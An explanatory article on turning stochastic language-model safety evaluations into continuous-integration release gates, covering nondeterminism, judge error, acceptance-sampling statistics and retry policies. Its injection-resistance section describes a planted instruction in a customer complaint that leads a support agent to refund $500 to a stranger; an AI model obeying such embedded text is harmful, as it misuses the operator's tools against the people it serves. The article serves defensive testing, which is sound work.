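# Using stochastic safety evaluations as hard release gates in continuous integration

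## What a safety gate does and why its result varies

A safety gate is an automatic check that blocks a software release if the new version behaves unsafely in testing. Teams that build on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, increasingly place these gates in continuous integration. In continuous integration, developers merge small changes into a shared codebase, usually at least daily, and a server builds and tests the whole product after each change.

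### From a code change to a release

A developer edits the code and asks to merge the edit into the main copy. The continuous integration server assembles a build, which is a candidate version of the system, and runs tests on it. In a language-model product, the build includes the prompts, model version and settings as well as the code, because they all shape how the system behaves. Rewording one line of a prompt therefore produces a new build. If the tests pass, the change enters the main copy, and slower tests usually follow before customers receive it.

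The same test in this pipeline can be a hard gate or an advisory check. The server blocks the merge or release of a build that fails a hard gate. If the build fails an advisory check, the server reports the failure but lets the build through, and an engineer decides whether to act on it.

Engineers developed hard gates for tests with fixed answers. A function that adds 20% tax to $50 should return $60 every time, and any other result means it has a bug. Some ordinary tests pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Engineers call these tests flaky and mostly treat the flakiness as a defect to remove. In a language-model product, however, variation is part of how the product works.

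### Two tests, from prompt to verdict

A refusal test sends the build a harmful request that it should decline, such as a request for a text message that poses as a bank and asks for the reader's password. A program called a judge then labels the build's reply safe or unsafe. If the build declined and offered to explain how to spot such messages, the judge labels the reply safe and the trial passes, but if the build wrote a ready-to-send message, the judge labels it unsafe and the trial fails. The judge is usually a second language model that applies written criteria, because refusals are worded in too many ways for a keyword search.

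Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran this procedure for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent 264 prompts to eight openly downloadable models, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Language-model judges scored whether each response legitimised the harm or enabled it. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the disguised ones.

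An injection-resistance test hides the attack in material that the system reads while doing a harmless task. For example, the system might be a customer-support agent, a program in which a language model can look up orders, issue refunds and pass cases to a person. The user asks it to summarise a complaint, in which the test's author has planted a sentence telling the agent to refund $500 to a stranger's account. The agent responds with a summary, a refund order or both. Here the judge can be a few lines of ordinary code that search the agent's log for a refund and fail the trial if they find one.

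Each of these examples is one trial, meaning one run of one test against one build. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) distinguish a verdict on a single run from a verdict that combines several runs of the same input, and they argue that language models need the combined kind. The three popular open-source testing tools they examined, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, had no way to combine repeat runs at the time. A team that used those tools without modifying them would have based its verdict on one trial.

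### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score zᵢ has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

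*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a support agent with four possible next moves. Given identical requests at a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 63.7% of the time (score 2.5), escalates the case 20.2% (1.35), asks a question 14.2% (1.0) and denies the request 1.9% (−1.0). At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores produce a denial less than once in a thousand requests. If denial were the unsafe move, a single trial would almost always miss it at either temperature.

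Small differences also grow because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. A different token early on can lead to a different sentence or, in an agent, a different action.

### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Many teams do this expecting identical answers, but the answers often differ because the scores can shift slightly between runs.

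The variation in a gate's result begins with rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It adds 1,000 and 4, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000; adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. So the total depends on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model serving. The final digit of the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 changes with the order of addition in bfloat16, but not in a 32-bit format.

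The order changes because a server groups incoming requests into a batch, and its low-level routines split up long sums partly according to the size of that batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the hardware does not behave randomly, despite a common belief that it does. If the server processes exactly the same batch twice, the results match to the last bit. But users can't control how busy the server is, so the batch size varies between requests, and the last digits of the scores vary with it.

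This usually doesn't change the output, because the leading token is far ahead, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different system configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how tightly the changes cluster around near-ties. They ran a small model over 32,640 word choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Even such a low rate per word adds up over a long answer. In their separate experiment on mathematics problems, 53.8% of the unmodified model's answers differed somewhere between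 the two conditions. Thinking Machines Lab asked a much larger model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

For a safety gate, the worrying near-tie is between a word that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) retested 55 items, most of them safety prompts, whose labels had already changed with batching. On ordinary serving software, 22 of the labels changed again. None changed when the server used batch-invariant arithmetic, which fixes the order of addition regardless of batch size. This is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how common it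 is, because the items were chosen for their instability.

Batch-invariant arithmetic is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job that took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026), which presents a method with less slowdown, suggests that lost speed may be why deterministic serving is mostly confined to debugging and verification. Caching, where a server reuses work it has already done on the opening of a prompt, can also make results vary. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested caching without batching by sending every request alone. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can also change the order of addition.

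A team that runs its own model could accept the overhead of full determinism, fix the random seed and get the same result from its gate every time a build is tested. Failures would be easier to reproduce and debug, but the gate would be no better at measuring how often customers get unsafe answers. If a build answers a certain prompt unsafely in 2% of draws, a team using a fixed seed would see the same draw on every run, most likely a safe one.

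### Models that change under the same name

Many teams rent their model from a provider and access it by name over the internet. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for provider changes that materially affect users without corresponding public disclosure. These may be changes to the model's weights or to something around them, such as a safety filter or a hidden system prompt.

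Providers change the model behind some names by design. The model behind "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months while the name stayed the same. Teams usually guard against this by requesting a dated snapshot, and all nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offered dated or versioned names. But none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one in the published safety evaluation.

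In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in 189 model endpoints by sending each one the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, and no provider confirmed the details, so the causes of these shifts in output are unknown.

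A silent update can change the failure rate, the true long-run share of trials in which the build behaves unsafely, whereas sampling and batching only scatter individual results around that rate. The team is then in effect testing a new build under the old build's name. If a test fails after a harmless code edit, the provider's change may be the cause, and last week's pass may not apply to the current system.

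### Tools and retrieved data

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. Web pages and database rows can change between runs, and a search tool may time out in one run but not in the next. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording tool outputs, or substituting fixed copies, before comparing two runs.

An injection-resistance test can pass because the agent never saw the attack. This can happen when the planted instruction is in a document that the agent must find by searching. If the search returns other documents that day, the agent takes no unsafe action and the trial passes, even though it did not test the build's resistance. A sound test therefore confirms that the hostile text reached the model before counting a pass.

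### The judge

The verdict can change even when the response stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language-model judges compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly, and their verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the version of each of four judges and set the temperature to zero, but between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. In both studies, the judges mostly chose the better of two answers, a task with many close calls. Safe-or-unsafe labels may well be steadier on clear cases, so these figures should not go straight into a gate's error budget, but they do show that the choice of judge matters a great deal.

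A judge can also make the same mistake on every run. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to label too many safe responses unsafe. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset but still wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless responses. Rerunning a test averages out random variation in a judge's labels, but it doesn't correct consistent mistakes.

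### When every test must pass

The simplest hard gate runs each test once and blocks the build if any test fails. If *n* independent tests each pass with probability *p*, a run passes the gate with probability pⁿ. With 200 tests that each pass 99.9% of the time, this probability is about 0.82, so about 18% of runs fail. If each test passes 99% of the time, about 87% of runs fail.

| Each test passes | Runs that fail with 50 tests | With 200 tests | With 1,000 tests |
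|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% of the time | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 99.9% of the time | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99% of the time | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Adding tests makes the gate stricter even if the build and the rule stay the same. With 200 tests, keeping failed runs to 5% requires each test to fail no more than about once in 3,900 trials. The models in the MLCommons benchmark had a far higher average unsafe rate, 11.08% on plain prompts. A system with that rate would pass 200 such tests less than once in a billion runs.

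The calculation assumes that tests fail independently. In practice, one provider update or one erratic judge can make many tests fail together. For the same failure rate per test, fewer runs then fail, but each failed run contains more failures.

A gate can raise a false alarm, blocking a build whose failure rate is acceptable, or give a false pass, letting through a build whose failure rate is unacceptable. Whether a result is a mistake depends on the maximum failure rate the team decides to accept. In the 99.9% case, the 18% of runs that fail are all false alarms if the team accepts one unsafe response in a thousand, and the 82% that succeed are all false passes if it does not.

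The gate's colour also doesn't show how the risk is spread across tests. Suppose that in one build each of 200 tests fails once in a thousand trials, while in another 199 tests never fail and one fails in every fifth trial. The average failure rate is 0.1% in both, and the gate blocks the first build 18% of the time and the second 20%. But the second build has a serious weakness in one place, and the gate lets it through in four runs out of five.

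A green or red result changes the probability that a build is unacceptable, but doesn't settle the question. Suppose 90% of builds pass each test 99.9% of the time, which the team accepts, and the other 10% pass each test only 99% of the time, which it does not. After a green result, the chance that the build is unacceptable falls from 10% to about 2%. After a red result, it rises to about 35%, so nearly two-thirds of blocked builds are acceptable.

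## What a pass threshold guarantees: the theory of acceptance sampling

A gate can allow some failures. If a team requires 95% of trials to be safe, for example, a build with five unsafe responses in 100 still passes. Manufacturers have used rules like this since the 1920s to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting only part of it. With the theory behind these rules, called acceptance sampling, a team can calculate the chance that a gate will pass a build with a given failure rate.

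### From telephone equipment to an international standard

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the theory in the Bell telephone system to make inspection cheaper. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929), they promised consumers "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality" at the lowest inspection cost. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) let inspectors look up how many pieces to examine and how many defects to allow.

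The US military adopted the method during the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, uses bullets to explain why. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested would have risked malfunctions in battle.

The wartime tables grew into a military standard, MIL-STD-105, whose 1989 edition is the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*. After the military withdrew it, civilian bodies continued it as the American standard Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859 (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). The current international edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, was published in January 2026 and replaced one from 1999.

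### How a plan decides

In a sampling plan, an inspector draws *n* pieces at random from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the lot if no more than *c* of them are defective. For a safety gate, the build corresponds to the lot, each trial to a piece, and an unsafe response to a defect. The gate that requires 95 safe responses in 100 trials has *n* = 100 and *c* = 5.

If the build's failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of passing is

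P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to place *k* failures among *n* trials, and the rest of the term is the probability of each arrangement. The sum adds the probabilities of 0 through *c* failures. If every test must pass, *c* = 0 and the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies the formula to the 95% threshold, with 100 trials and then with 1,000.

| True failure rate of the build | Chance of passing with 100 trials, 5 failures allowed | With 1,000 trials, 50 failures allowed |
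|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 79% | 95% |
| 5% | 62% | 54% |
| 6% | 44% | 10% |
| 8% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A plot of either column against the failure rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal gate's curve would stay at 100% up to the highest acceptable failure rate and then drop straight to zero. The curve for 100 trials slopes gently. A 100-trial gate almost always passes a build that fails 2% of the time and rarely passes one that fails 10% of the time, but for rates in between the result depends heavily on luck. With 1,000 trials the drop is much steeper, but a build whose true failure rate is exactly 5% still passes about half the time, and no number of trials will change that while the threshold stays at 95%.

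### The two risks

Dodge and Romig named the two risks of a sampling plan. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot whose quality is normal and satisfactory. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot whose quality is the worst the consumer will tolerate. In a safety gate, these are the chances of a false alarm and a false pass.

The producer's risk and consumer's risk can be calculated only after the team chooses two failure rates, one it is willing to ship and one it is not. Suppose a team using the 100-trial gate accepts a rate of 2% and considers 10% unacceptable. The producer's risk is then about 1.5% and the consumer's risk about 6%. If the team instead considers 5% unacceptable, the consumer's risk for the same gate rises to 62%.

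The number of trials a team needs depends largely on the gap between the acceptable and unacceptable failure rates. A gate needs nearly 400 trials to have a 95% chance of passing a build with a 2% failure rate and a 95% chance of blocking one with a 5% failure rate. If the unacceptable rate is 3% instead, it needs about 2,600. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, warns that people who ignore this gap get a flawed picture of the risk.

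People often read a 95% threshold as a promise that the failure rate is below 5%, but that promise would need a much stricter rule. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying language models with imperfect judges, sets out a baseline test for the case where the labels are correct. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above a limit α, and it certifies the model only if the observed rate is low enough to make that assumption implausible. With a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model at the limit, the observed rate must be no higher than

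α − 1.645 √(α(1 − α)/n).

For a 5% limit and 100 trials, the highest observed failure rate that passes is 1.4%, so the team can allow only one failure rather than five. This stricter gate would block a build with a true failure rate of 2% about 60% of the time. A team that wants both a strong guarantee and few false alarms has to run more trials.

According to NIST, the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A build that passes with five failures in 100 trials could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 10%. A team that wants to report the rate should publish the number of failures and trials, because a pass result shows neither.

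### Gates that allow no failures

Many teams are reluctant to write down an allowed number of unsafe responses. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes a release process for language-model products in which the typical gate is zero critical safety failures. Liang adds that completing a test suite without a critical failure doesn't prove that the probability of one is zero.

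A longer clean run supports a lower limit on the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given limit, the team needs enough trials that a build with exactly that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time.

- For a limit of 5%, the team needs 59 clean trials.
- For a limit of 1%, it needs 299.
- For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

The 95% confidence describes the gate, which would stop a build at the limit at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that a particular build that passed is safe enough, because that also depends on how many bad builds the team produces.

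A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same numbers. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small, so the upper limit on *p* after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, which is 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites. Seven are large enough that a build with a 1% failure rate would falsely pass less than 5% of the time, but none is large enough to achieve this for a build with a 0.1% failure rate. A build with that lower rate would complete the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without a failure 59.4% of the time, and the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another such set, 73.1% of the time.

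A clean run is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares a model with a failure rate of 0.1% and one with half that rate. A clean run of 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely for the worse model as for the better one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. To show a rate below one in 100,000 at the same 95% confidence, a team would need 299,572 clean trials. The military standard is also limited for rare defects. Its tables stop at one defect in 10,000, and the Department of Defense describes them as unsuitable where manufacturers can achieve defect rates in parts per million.

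Zero-failure gates also raise many false alarms. The 299-trial gate blocks a build with a failure rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time, although that rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. Allowing a few failures in a longer run reduces false alarms without weakening the guarantee. Each plan below passes a build with a 1% failure rate no more than 5% of the time.

| Trials | Failures allowed | How often it blocks a build with a 0.1% rate | A build with a 0.5% rate |
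|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26% | 78% |
| 473 | 1 | 8% | 68% |
| 628 | 2 | 3% | 61% |
| 1,049 | 5 | under 0.1% | 43% |

So a gate that tolerates five failures can be as strict as one that tolerates none. The last column shows that a build whose failure rate is half the limit still often fails the gate under every plan. A team whose builds are usually that close to the limit will need either a better product or far more trials.

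Dodge and Romig found a similar pattern in factories. They considered lots of 1,000 pieces that normally contained 0.45% defects, and they wanted at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed met that target but rejected 28.7% of normal lots. Inspectors then had to check the rest of each rejected lot, which raised the average number of pieces inspected per lot to 340. A larger sample of 170, with two defects allowed, lowered that average to 205.

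### Tightening and relaxing the rule

A single plan treats each lot as if it had no history. The military and international standards add switching rules, which change the plan according to recent results. The Department of Defense starts a supplier on normal inspection and applies these rules:

- If inspectors reject two lots within any five in a row, they move to tightened inspection, which usually means the same sample size with fewer defects allowed.
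- If they accept five lots in a row under tightened inspection, they return to normal.
- If the rejections under tightened inspection reach five, they stop accepting lots under the standard until the supplier has taken corrective action.
- If they accept ten lots in a row under normal inspection with few defects in the samples, and production is steady, they may move to reduced inspection.

Resubmissions don't count toward the tally of rejected lots, so a supplier can't improve its record by offering the same lot again. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, makes returning to normal inspection harder by requiring the supplier to correct the cause of the defects as well as have five lots accepted.

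For example, suppose these rules tighten the gate with 100 trials from five allowed failures to three. If a team keeps producing builds with a 5% failure rate, the normal gate passes 62% of them, but there is a 63% chance that it blocks at least two of the first five and triggers the tightened gate. The tightened gate passes only 26% of such builds, and there is a more than 99% chance that it blocks five of them before it passes five in a row. The team must then stop and fix the cause. If the builds have a 2% failure rate instead, the chance of triggering the tightened gate in the first five builds is about 0.2%.

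Switching rules therefore catch a persistent problem that a single gate would often miss. They help less with a sudden change, because the normal gate still applies to the first bad build.

The 2026 international edition adds a further relaxation called skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots from a supplier with a consistently good record. Teams should be more cautious about copying this step. ISO intends its methods for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. Swapping the model or rewriting the main prompt can break that continuity between builds, because the good record then belongs to a different system. After such a change, it makes sense to return at least to normal inspection.

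### Deming's objection to relying on inspection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought companies relied far too heavily on inspection. One of the principles in the Deming Institute's *14 Points for Management* is "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". He wanted manufacturers to build quality into the product from the start so that they would no longer need to inspect everything.

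A statistical argument supports this advice. Suppose every build a team produces has a failure rate of 3%. A gate with 100 trials and five allowed failures passes 92% of these builds and blocks 8%, but the blocked builds are as safe as the others, so the gate delays some releases without protecting anyone. Only a change to the product, such as better prompts or tighter limits on what an agent may do, would lower the failure rate. Similarly, when a factory produces defects independently at a constant rate, the number of defects in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the lot.

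Deming also derived a rule for when to inspect. Depending on the costs and the defect rate, a company should inspect every piece or none, but never just a sample. The rule assumes that the company monitors its process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. Papadakis, an engineer who supervised inspection systems in manufacturing, studied cases of the rule in practice and found that companies saved money by inspecting every piece where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that companies would then improve the process until they could stop inspecting. In several of the cases, the process did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

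Deming assumed a stable process, but software teams build gates because their process is not stable. Each build contains a deliberate change, and the provider may have altered the model as well. A gate is worth having to the extent that builds differ from one another. If 90% of builds have a failure rate of 2% and the other 10% have a rate of 10%, the same 100-trial gate reduces the share of bad builds from 10% overall to less than 1% among those that pass.

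Inspection can also push a producer to improve. Dodge and Romig reported that their procedures led factories to control quality during production, because inspecting every piece in failed lots was costly. ISO makes this purpose explicit, citing the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". The pressure works only if the producer responds by fixing the product, but software developers often have the easier option of running the gate again.

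Deming's argument still applies when a team's builds all have about the same failure rate. A stricter threshold will block more builds without making any of them safer if that rate is too high, and most of the red results will be false alarms if it is acceptable.

### Where a build differs from a batch of parts

In Dodge and Romig's procedure, when a sample from a factory lot fails, inspectors check every remaining piece and workers replace the defective ones. This full inspection allows the procedure to limit the average share of defects that reach the consumer. When a release gate blocks a build, developers can't inspect it this way because, unlike a lot, it has no fixed set of responses to check. They have to change it, which produces a new build with an unknown failure rate. The nearest equivalent to full inspection is a filter that checks each response before the customer sees it.

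Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguishes enumerative from analytic studies. An enumerative study counts the units of a certain class in an existing set, for example to set a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study guides action on a process to improve its future product. A release decision concerns future responses, so it belongs with the analytic studies. The sampling formula accounts for chance in which responses were sampled on the day of the test, but not for a change in the model or the customers a month later.

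Dodge and Romig's version of the theory also assumes that inspection never overlooks a defect. Judges make mistakes, and zero-failure gates are especially sensitive to them. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, a perfectly safe build will fail the 299-trial gate 99.8% of the time. If the judge instead misses a fifth of unsafe responses, a build with a 1% failure rate will pass about 9% of the time rather than 5%. People can review the handful of responses a judge flags and clear those flagged by mistake, but the unsafe responses it misses are hidden among hundreds of passes.

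#### Test prompts are not a random sample of use

Inferring a lot's quality from a sample depends on random sampling. Dodge and Romig describe drawing numbered chips from a mixing bowl to choose which pieces to inspect. Few safety suites choose their prompts at random. Developers usually write or collect prompts that seem likely to cause trouble.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures to fix, so it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how the system will perform in use, so its tests must match the operational profile, meaning the mix of requests that users send. Zhao illustrates the distinction with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000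 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The failure rate in use is an average over types of request, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a build fails on 10% of jailbreak prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. On a suite with equal numbers of each, its failure rate is about 5%. If only one real request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, its failure rate in use is about 0.11%. Zhao notes that a team can test the difficult types more often and then reweight the results, but this requires knowing how common each type is in use. Without that knowledge, the 5% is useful for comparing builds on the same suite but is a poor estimate of how often customers will see a failure.

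The mismatch can also hide failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested an open model on math problems generated from a template and found that about 82% of its failures occurred when the question contained one particular value. A suite without that value would have made the model look far more reliable than it was. Liang recommends turning every failure found in production into a permanent test. This is a good way to prevent repeats, but it gradually fills the suite with old failures and makes it even less representative of ordinary use.

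Kaur measured how far two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from everyday requests by comparing them with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent them.

Prompts in a suite also tend to resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size. Many prompts often come from one template, and a build that resists one version will probably resist the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 299 trials carry about as much information as 157 independent ones. By the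 rule of three, a run with no failures would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1.9% rather than 1%.

#### Attackers choose their inputs

Acceptance sampling bounds the failure rate over randomly drawn items, but attackers look for the prompts that a system handles badly. Suppose one in every 1,000 ways of phrasing a request gets an unsafe response from a build. A gate that draws 299 phrasings at random has a 74% chance of finding none of them. An attacker who finds one can use it in every attempt and share it with others, so the failure rate under attack may be close to 100% even though the rate over random phrasings is 0.1%.

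For this reason Zhao separates reliability, which is performance under stated conditions of use, from security, which is protection against threats. Good evidence of reliability does not replace a security argument. An injection-resistance test is mainly a security test, and a sampling plan can show only that the attacks in the suite rarely succeed.

When people attack a build and adapt as they go, the number of prompts they send is the wrong number to put in the formula. Kaur's analysis counts 100 prompts from one expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. How much evidence a failed attack provides also depends on how well the method works against systems already known to be vulnerable. If a campaign would break an unsafe build 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign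 provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign would also break the safe build 90% of the time, its failure provides no evidence.

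## How repeated trials, retries and early stopping change the odds

A team that doesn't trust a single run can run each test several times, but it then needs a rule for combining the results into a pass or fail. Suppose a build answers one harmful prompt unsafely 20% of the time, and the team runs that prompt three times. The test passes 99.2% of the time if one safe response is enough, 89.6% of the time if at least two must be safe, and 51.2% of the time if all three must be.

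### Any, most or all

These figures assume independent trials. Under an any-pass rule, the test fails only when all three responses are unsafe, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Under an all-pass rule, it passes only when all three are safe, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Under a majority rule, it also passes for the three sequences with exactly one unsafe response, which adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384 to that probability.

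| How often the prompt fails | Passes with one trial | Any of three | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

Majority voting only checks whether a prompt fails more than half the time. If the failure rate is lower than that, extra trials make the prompt more likely to pass. With 11 trials instead of three, the prompt that fails 20% of the time passes 98.8% of the time. A majority vote makes more sense when a judge labels one fixed response several times, because that response is either safe or not and the vote can cancel random labelling errors. Three different responses to one prompt are separate events, and a safe one doesn't make an unsafe one less harmful.

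Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, chooses the all-pass rule for agents in businesses. Each scenario runs *k* times and passes only if every run passes, a measure called pass^k. Song requires a rate of 100% for safety rules and suggests 95% for ordinary quality.

The all-pass rule suits safety because users can retry too. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures a prompt's risk by how many responses someone must sample before an unsafe one appears. If a prompt produces an unsafe response 20% of the time and the samples are independent, it takes five attempts on average to get one, and someone who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one.

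The all-pass rule has the same weakness as any plan that allows no failures. If 200 prompts each fail once in a thousand trials, running each prompt five times instead of once raises the chance of blocking the build from 18% to 63%. Yet five runs are still too few to catch many weaknesses, with only a 67% chance of exposing the prompt that fails 20% of the time and about a 10% chance of exposing one that fails 2% of the time. The team would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of catching the 20% prompt.

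Counting failures per prompt makes better use of repeated trials. In one build, each of 200 prompts might have a 0.1% chance of failing per trial, while in another, one prompt might have a 20% chance and the rest never fail. A gate that runs each prompt once can hardly tell these builds apart. If it runs each prompt ten times and blocks the build when any prompt fails at least twice, it blocks the first build 0.9% of the time and the second 62% of the time.

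### Retrying after a failure

Many continuous integration systems rerun a test only when it fails, and accept the result if a rerun passes. This takes less time than running every test three times, but a test allowed two retries has the same chance of passing as one that always runs three times and needs only one pass. *De-Flake Your Tests*, by Ziftci and Cavalcanti, describes such a rule at Google for tests that developers have labelled flaky, which need to pass only one of several runs.

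For ordinary software, the rule has a sound basis. *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that failed whenever a server took too long to start. The slow start was unrelated to the change the developer wanted to merge. If the change had broken the code outright, the test would have failed on every run, so a single pass is good evidence that something else caused the failure.

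That reasoning fails when the fault itself is intermittent. A build that writes a phishing message in one response out of five still has the weakness when it produces the other four. Its second response will usually be safe, so a safe retry is almost no evidence about whether the first failure was real.

Retries can disable a gate almost completely. If 200 prompts each fail 1% of the time, a gate that runs each prompt once blocks the build in 87% of runs. With two retries per prompt, it blocks the build in about one run in 5,000. Customers still get the same share of unsafe responses. Lam and colleagues note that Google has reported rerunning failed tests ten times. Under that policy, even a prompt that fails 80% of the time would pass 91% of the time.

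Rerunning the whole gate has a similar effect. Suppose the gate runs 100 trials and allows five failures, and a developer may run it up to three times and needs only one pass. The chance that a build with a 10% failure rate passes then rises from about 6% to about 16%. For a build with a 5% failure rate, it rises from 62% to 94%.

The team should rerun a trial if it produced no evidence because the model's server returned an error or the planted instruction never reached the agent. It should also record how often this happens, because reruns can bias the result. For example, a ready-to-send phishing message is usually longer than a refusal, so a time limit could cut off unsafe responses more often than safe ones, and replacing the lost trials would then make the build look safer than it is. If a trial produces an unsafe response, the team should count it whatever later trials show.

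### Repeats are not new prompts

Running 200 prompts ten times each gives 2,000 results, but they provide less information than results from 2,000 different prompts. Some prompts are easier for a build to refuse than others, so results from the same prompt tend to agree. The correction that Kaur applied to prompts from one template also works for repeats of one prompt. It divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 results provide about as much information as 2,000/5.5 ≈ 364 independent trials. A repeat is as informative as a new prompt when ρ is 0, because every prompt then has the same failure rate, and adds nothing when ρ is 1, because each prompt then always passes or always fails. For values in between, no number of repeats can make one prompt worth more than 1/ρ independent trials.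 When ρ is 0.5, that limit is two per prompt, or 400 in all, so ten runs per prompt already provide most of the information that repeats can.

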